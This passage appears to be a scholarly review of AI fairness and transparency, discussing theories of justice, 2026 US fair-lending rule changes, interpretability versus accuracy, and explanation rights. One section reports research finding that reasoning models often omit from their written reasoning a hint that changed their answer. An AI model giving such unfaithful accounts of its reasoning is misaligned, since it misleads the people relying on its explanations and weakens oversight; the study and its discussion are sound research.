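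The jury example is harder than Basl and colleagues make it look, because accuracy is itself part of justice in a criminal trial. Suppose juries convicted 20 of every 1,000 innocent defendants and a machine would convict five. Keeping juries would then mean convicting 15 more of those innocent people, each of whom could also complain of injustice. The example makes it plausible that accuracy isn't the only thing that matters in a trial, but it doesn't show how much accuracy a society should give up to keep juries.

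### Does pluralism need a theory of justice?

A theory of justice might supply the missing weights. Gabriel, a researcher at DeepMind, takes his from the political philosopher John Rawls, who held that principles of distributive justice govern the "basic structure" of society, its major institutions and how they share out rights and opportunities. Gabriel argues that AI is now part of how this structure operates, because it influences who gets bail, welfare, loans and insurance, and that Rawls's principles therefore apply to AI in these settings. Under these principles, its use must be open to public justification, protect basic liberties and support fair equality of opportunity, and inequalities must work to the greatest benefit of the worst off.

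Unlike Basl and colleagues, Rawls ranked his principles. Basic liberties come before fair opportunity, which comes before the interests of the worst off. Adopting his theory would also change what a lender is obliged to do. Basl and colleagues treat benefiting the worst off as something a bank with a social mission may choose to do. Gabriel counts access to credit among the things that shape people's life chances, so he would require more of a bank's AI than nondiscrimination. He wants such systems to actively reduce the effects of bias elsewhere in society.

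In *A Justice-Led Approach to AI Innovation*, Alex John London (2024) objects to judging each setting by its own norms. Injustice in housing can lead to worse results at school even if the school breaks no norm of fairness in education. An organisation that asks only which principle fits its own setting could miss this. Basl and colleagues are open to this objection because they tell organisations to consider the causes of injustice "within the space" in which they operate. London also criticises frameworks modelled on research ethics, the field Basl and colleagues draw on for informed consent, for focusing on separate interactions between investigators and participants.

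In London's alternative theory, justice secures everyone's freedom to form and pursue their own plan of life. Governments would have more to do than companies under this theory, since London relies on public institutions, funding and incentives to correct injustices that no single organisation caused. A bank that accepted the theory would still need to decide whom to lend to. Gabriel also leaves questions open, calling for more research and public discussion of what substantively fair outcomes look like. Both theories would need the same process of specification as any other principle.

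Basl and colleagues can therefore keep their pluralism as a working method, especially for organisations whose staff and customers will never agree on Rawls. But they need to explain how to weigh the principles, because otherwise an organisation could give most weight to whichever principle burdens it least. Their verdict on COMPAS needs a reason, and London provides one. Each person has a strong claim to equal standing before criminal justice institutions, so algorithms that repeat a history of oppression there are unjust.

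### Lending law in December 2026

Basl and colleagues say that complying with discrimination law isn't enough for justice. US lending law has since become a good test of that claim. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 forbids lenders to discriminate on grounds that now include race, sex and age. The dispute is over "disparate impact", which occurs when a neutral policy affects groups unequally and the lender can't show a good business reason for it.

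The National Consumer Law Center's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections* traces the "effects test" to a 1977 version of Regulation B, the rule that implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) removed the test in April 2026. The CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026) argues that the Act's text does not mention effects and that the old rule relied on legislative history, such as a Senate report stating that courts and agencies could look at the effects of a lender's practices. Under the new rule, a lender breaks the Act only by discriminating intentionally.

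The Supreme Court has never decided whether the Act itself allows disparate-impact claims. The National Fair Housing Alliance and three other organisations challenged the rule in May 2026. According to Consumer Finance Monitor (2026), they didn't ask the court to suspend the rule during the case, so it took effect on 21 July, and the parties will file arguments until 12 January 2027. Two more groups sued in Massachusetts on 29 October, as Rouzer (2026) reports in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*.

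Home loans are an exception because the Fair Housing Act also covers them, and the Supreme Court ruled in 2015 that this law allows disparate-impact claims. The housing department, HUD, wants to delete its own regulations on such claims and leave the matter to the courts, but this was still a proposal in August (HUD 2026). Deleting the regulations would not overturn the Supreme Court's ruling. As of December 2026, a rejected applicant can still challenge a mortgage model over its unjustified effects, but Regulation B no longer supports the same challenge to a credit card model.

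HUD defends its position partly on grounds of fairness, arguing that liability for unequal effects pushes organisations to consider race and treat some groups differently to balance the results. Equal treatment and more equal outcomes do conflict here, and the federal government has put equal treatment first. Basl and colleagues would choose which to prioritise based on the context.

A lender that defined fairness as compliance would have been committed to less after 21 July, even though its software and customers hadn't changed. This supports the claim that compliance isn't enough. But Basl and colleagues treat the law mainly as a minimum that ethics exceeds, and the law can also forbid what an organisation believes justice requires. The new rule bans some of the special credit programmes that for-profit lenders have used to reach groups with poor access to credit. A bank that concluded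 it owed reparative justice to people it once excluded could still direct its advertising at them, but it might not be able to offer them their own loan programme.

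## Transparency: why it matters, to whom, and in what form

Basl and colleagues want organisations that promise transparency to work out which values it serves in a particular use, and who needs it, before choosing among four forms of transparency. A lender, for example, might owe reasons to its applicants and error rates to a regulator, but neither to its competitors.

### Five reasons for openness

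The first reason Basl and colleagues give for transparency is justice. A decision-subject, the person a decision is about, can't judge whether the decision was fair if she can't see how the decision-maker reached it. Decision-makers also often owe her due consideration, which means hearing her out and taking the details of her circumstances seriously. A parole board, for example, should make a good-faith effort to understand a prisoner's life before it rules on release.

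The other four reasons are compliance, autonomy, knowledge and trust. If a system is completely opaque, nobody can tell whether it relies on race, or therefore check that it complies with discrimination law. Opacity limits autonomy because a rejected applicant who doesn't know the reason can't work out what to change before she reapplies. It also limits knowledge when an algorithm finds a pattern that might lead to a new treatment but researchers can't see what it is. People are also less likely to trust and accept decisions they don't understand.

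Trust is the weakest of these reasons, because an organisation can win as much trust with a misleading explanation as with an accurate one.

The right information also depends on who receives it. *Legally-Informed Explainable AI* (2025) distinguishes people who make decisions with the help of AI, the people those decisions are about (decision-subjects), and the lawyers who represent people in court. It argues that decision-subjects need enough information to contest a decision, which may include information about their legal rights. For example, a rejected applicant may need to know the appeal deadline as much as the reason for the rejection.

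### Four forms of transparency

Basl and colleagues describe four commitments an organisation could make:

- **Interpretability:** experts can determine how the system turns inputs into outputs.
- **Explainability:** the organisation can give stakeholders an explanation they can understand as justifying a decision.
- **Justified opacity:** the organisation uses a system that nobody can fully interpret, but is open about its reasons, such as greater accuracy.
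- **Auditability:** people can check a sample of decisions, or patterns in them, against stated values. Nobody could explain everything a self-driving car does, for instance, but an audit could explain particular decisions.

An interpretable system may still lack a justifying explanation. Suppose a lender rejects everyone with less than five years of loan history. Anyone can understand the rule, but Taylor (2023), in *Explanation and the Right to Explanation*, points out that loan history might show that a person uses credit responsibly, or it might merely correlate with wealth. The second would be a worse reason to reject someone, and people can't tell from the rule which reason applies.

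In *Justifiability and AI*, Babic, Cohen and Savulescu (2026) give a starker example. They imagine a simple, transparent and otherwise fair system for allocating donated organs that disadvantages patients who drive a red sports car. Patients would trust this system less if they understood it perfectly.

The definition of explainability requires that people can understand an explanation as justifying the decision, but it doesn't require the explanation to be true. That is a gap, since Basl and colleagues want explainability partly because people need to know which considerations led to the decision, and they can't learn that from a false explanation.

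### Three cases

Basl and colleagues apply the method to three uses of AI. One is a tool that reliably diagnoses certain conditions and does little harm when it is wrong. Here openness serves health, safety and reliability, so they recommend justified opacity together with audits. The clinic would tell patients that the tool is hard to interpret but accurate, and would keep checking its accuracy.

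The clinic would have to sample small groups of patients more heavily in its audits. Suppose the tool is wrong 12% of the time for a group that makes up 5% of patients. A random audit of 400 diagnoses would include about 20 people from this group and find two or three errors, too few to reveal the problem with any confidence.

The answer would change if an interpretable tool did equally well, or if the clinic never learned the correct diagnoses and so had nothing to audit the tool against. Higher stakes would make accuracy matter more, but also a doctor's ability to notice a mistake. Rich Caruana and colleagues gave an example in *Intelligible Models for Healthcare* (2015), which Basl and colleagues cite. Models trained on hospital records learned that pneumonia patients with asthma were less likely to die. This was true in the records, but only because hospitals had given those patients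 intensive care. A hospital that used the prediction to decide which pneumonia patients to send home would have endangered those with asthma. Researchers caught the problem because they could read one of the models.

In drug discovery, where algorithms identify promising treatments, the main purpose of transparency is knowledge. Basl and colleagues therefore suggest interpretability, because seeing how the system picks a compound might teach scientists something about the disease. But it might show them only which features the system uses to make predictions, and those features needn't be causes. If a company only wanted a list of compounds to test, interpretability would matter much less, since laboratory work and clinical trials would show which ones worked. Babic and colleagues note that doctors have relied on paracetamol for decades without fully understanding how it relieves pain.

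Basl and colleagues say that lending needs both interpretability and explainability because openness there serves justice, autonomy and compliance. An explanation helps an applicant see whether the lender had a good reason to reject her, and interpretability lets experts check whether the system obeys the law. If the lender used an algorithm only to choose who receives a brochure, an occasional audit would probably be enough. If the algorithm looked for fraud, a detailed explanation could help fraudsters avoid detection, so the lender might give the details to a regulator and only a general account to customers.

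### Whether accuracy requires opacity

Opacity can be justified only if the opaque system does better than an interpretable one. Basl and colleagues say that organisations sometimes have to trade accuracy for interpretability, but they don't say how often or how much. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin had already argued against a general trade-off in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models* (2019), which they cite for other points.

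Rudin argued that when the data consist of meaningful variables, such as age or number of previous offences, simple models often predict about as well as complex ones. One of her examples was a list of three rules that predicted rearrest about as accurately as COMPAS. She also objected to explaining an opaque model with a second, simpler one. If the two always agreed, an organisation could use the simple model instead, and if they sometimes disagree, the explanation is sometimes wrong.

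The rule list is also a good example of interpretability without justification. One of its rules predicts that any man aged 18 to 20 will be rearrested. A judge can easily understand that rule, but being a 19-year-old man does not justify keeping somebody in jail.

Recent results mostly support Rudin when the data are tabular, as in a spreadsheet. *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (Selbæk and Hammer, 2026) compared models on 13 real datasets of this kind. Each model's score was the probability that it ranked a random positive case, such as a borrower who defaults, above a random negative one, so guessing would score 0.5.

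| Model | Average score |
|---|---|
| Four types of opaque model | 0.917 |
| Additive spline model (one curve per variable, added together) | 0.900 |
| Linear model | 0.883 |

Out of 100 such pairs, the opaque models would rank about 92 correctly and the additive model 90. The additive model does slightly worse because it can't represent interactions, such as debt being riskier for people with irregular incomes. These data therefore show a small trade-off between interpretability and accuracy. *XNNTab* (2025) describes an interpretable neural network that matched all the opaque models it was first compared with on two datasets and did slightly worse than two of them on a third. Interpretability can also require more training time. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) tested 16 interpretable methods on 216 datasets and found that those designed to produce very compact models took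 significantly longer to train.

Babic and colleagues favour interpretable models for critical decisions when such models are available, but think they are hard to build for text, images and complex health records. *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) says that deep neural networks generally perform best when data are plentiful, although other methods usually beat them on spreadsheet data. The dispute over the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability continues, partly because researchers lack an objective measure of interpretability, as critics of the trade-off say in *Improving Explanations* (2026).

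A lender should therefore find it much harder to justify an opaque model than a hospital that uses one to read X-rays. Either could test its case by building the best interpretable model it can and publishing the difference in accuracy. Rudin suggested something close to this, and it would provide a measurable standard for when opacity is justified, which the 2021 report lacks.

Organisations also defend secrecy on grounds unrelated to accuracy, saying that disclosure would expose trade secrets or help people game the system. Cofone and Strandburg (2026), in *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem*, argue that decision-makers can use such claims to hide bias or poor work, so they shouldn't be left to choose what to disclose. They propose that error rates trigger a legal presumption in favour of more disclosure, which the organisation would have to rebut. The presumption could apply,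 for example, if errors fell much more heavily on one social group. An audit could then show when opacity was no longer justified.

### Justifying a decision without explaining it

Babic and colleagues criticise LIME and SHAP, two popular software methods for explaining opaque models after the fact. If a loan applicant named Steve asks why he was turned down, LIME builds a simple linear model that gives the same result as the opaque one for applicants like him, and reports which factors mattered in the simple model. Another applicant would get a different simple model, because a straight line can match a curve closely at one point but not everywhere.

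Selbæk and Hammer measured how much such explanations convey by trying to rebuild the opaque models' predictions from them. The SHAP explanations accounted for about 80% of the variation in the predictions and the LIME explanations for about 54%, which rose to 76% after rescaling. Some of the loss may occur because the test combines individual explanations into one overall curve for each variable.

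Babic and colleagues conclude that organisations should justify the decisions of opaque systems instead of trying to explain them. They distinguish motivating reasons, which move someone to act, from normative reasons, which count in favour of the act. A man who gives blood only to get a free test for an infection has a motivating reason, but not a good normative one, because he puts other people at risk. On this view, a patient who is low in the queue for a kidney would be owed a moral argument about need, likely benefit and fairness, rather than an account of the computation.

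This works well for the diagnostic tool but badly for lending, because a bank can find a respectable reason for almost any rejection. If its system rejected a Black applicant because of her postcode, "your debts are high" might be a good reason to refuse the loan but a false account of why it was refused. Babic and colleagues compare their approach to an appeal court, which reviews the reasons a trial judge gave and not the judge's private motives. But they admit that evidence of a bribe would be relevant, and surely evidence of discrimination would be too. Since July 2026, Regulation B has recognised only intentional discrimination, which gives a rejected borrower even more reason to ask what actually caused the decision.

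### What decision-makers owe

Basl had doubts about starting from transparency even before the 2021 report came out. In the abstract for a seminar that January, *What We Owe to Decision Subjects*, Basl, Behrends and Grant (2021) called it "problematic" to centre the moral evaluation of automated decisions on transparency. They proposed starting with what decision-makers owe people, including evidential and moral consideration, and then asking how much transparency this requires.

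The full paper, *What We Owe to Decision-Subjects* (2023), followed two years later. In it, Grant, Behrends and Basl argue that automated systems sometimes breach duties of consideration, which are both epistemic (about knowledge and evidence) and practical (about action). They consider such breaches a weighty reason against using opaque systems.

The parole board in the 2021 report's example has both kinds of duty. It must try to understand the prisoner's life and take what it learns into account. An opaque risk score can interfere with both. Suppose a prisoner has completed a treatment programme, and the board can't tell whether his score reflects this. Adjusting for the programme might count it twice, and not adjusting might leave it out altogether.

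This raises doubts about the report's list of reasons, which places due consideration under justice as one of several things that transparency serves. A parole board could offer every form of transparency that applies to it and still fail the prisoner. It could publish a simple formula, explain each result and invite auditors in, even if the formula ignored everything he had done since his sentence began. Trust also looks less important, because a prisoner may accept a decision even though nobody considered his case. The report's method of starting from values still holds, but for decisions about people, organisations should start by asking what the decision-maker has to consider. This question doesn't arise for a drug-discovery program, because it has no decision-subject.

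### Judging outcomes instead

Taylor thinks people who want explanations of automated decisions are often asking for something nobody can give. It may be impossible to identify which factors made a difference to a complex system's output. People sometimes want a reason in the human sense, and a machine may not have one. A right to explanation would also require far more openness from banks and other institutions than anyone ever demanded of bank managers. In *No right to an explanation*, Karlan and Kugelberg (2025) likewise argue that a general right would often be unnecessary, unfeasible or poorly targeted, though they accept that explanations are sometimes important.

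Taylor therefore recommends judging systems by their outcomes. If a lending system consistently favours the rich, people can object to it without knowing how it works. This is a strong argument for audits, which can reveal patterns that no individual explanation would show.

But judging a system only by its outcomes misses part of the purpose of explanations. If two lenders reject the same 100 people and only one tells them what to change, the outcomes that day are identical, but only that lender's explanation helps them plan their next application. Vaassen (2022), in *AI, Opacity, and Personal Autonomy*, argues that even a reliable and fair system can undermine people's autonomy if they can't see how they could affect its decisions. Taylor concedes that it is unclear how well a focus on outcomes can protect fairness and autonomy.

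### Whether language models give their real reasons

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, can give reasons in plain language, which seems to offer an easy solution. Yanda Chen and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic tested whether such reasons are accurate in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor favoured a particular answer. When a model switched to the hinted answer, which suggests that the hint influenced it, they checked whether its written reasoning mentioned the hint.

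Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of these cases on average, and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. Both models date from early 2025, so the figures may not hold for current ones. But the results show that a fluent explanation can omit what changed the answer. People might well understand such an explanation as a justification, so it could meet the report's definition of explainability and still mislead them.

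A bank could run a similar test on its own system by changing only the postcode in an application. If the decision changes, the bank could check whether the stated reasons mention the postcode.

### The legal right to an explanation

European law gives people some right to an explanation. Douglas (2025) sets out the main provisions in *Understanding Right to Explanation and Automated Decision-Making in Europe's GDPR*. Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), people subject to fully automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects can ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved".

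The EU's Court of Justice clarified this phrase on 27 February 2025 in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a cheap contract because of an automated credit assessment. The court held that the customer was entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to the personal data. A complex formula would not be enough, but saying how far different data would have changed the result might be. A company that claims the information is a trade secret must give it to a court or data protection authority, which weighs the interests on both sides.

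The word "actually" rules out a plausible justification that has nothing to do with how the system works. Douglas doubts that opaque systems can meet such demands, since explanations produced after the fact are only approximations, and would restrict fully automated decisions to interpretable models. The court's suggestion is less demanding, because a lender can rerun even an opaque model with a higher income and report the result. The lender could still choose to mention one change and leave out an easier one.

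The EU's AI Act adds a right to "clear and meaningful explanations of the role of the AI system" in significant decisions based on the output of high-risk systems, even when a person makes the final decision. High-risk systems include most credit scoring. Under the Act as adopted in 2024, this right starts on 2 August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the main rules for high-risk systems.

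In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act entitles rejected credit applicants to the specific, principal reasons for the decision, so a lender can't just tell an applicant that her score was too low. But under the official commentary on Regulation B, the lender need not describe how or why a factor counted against her. A notice may therefore give only "length of residence" as a reason, without explaining what that has to do with repaying a loan.
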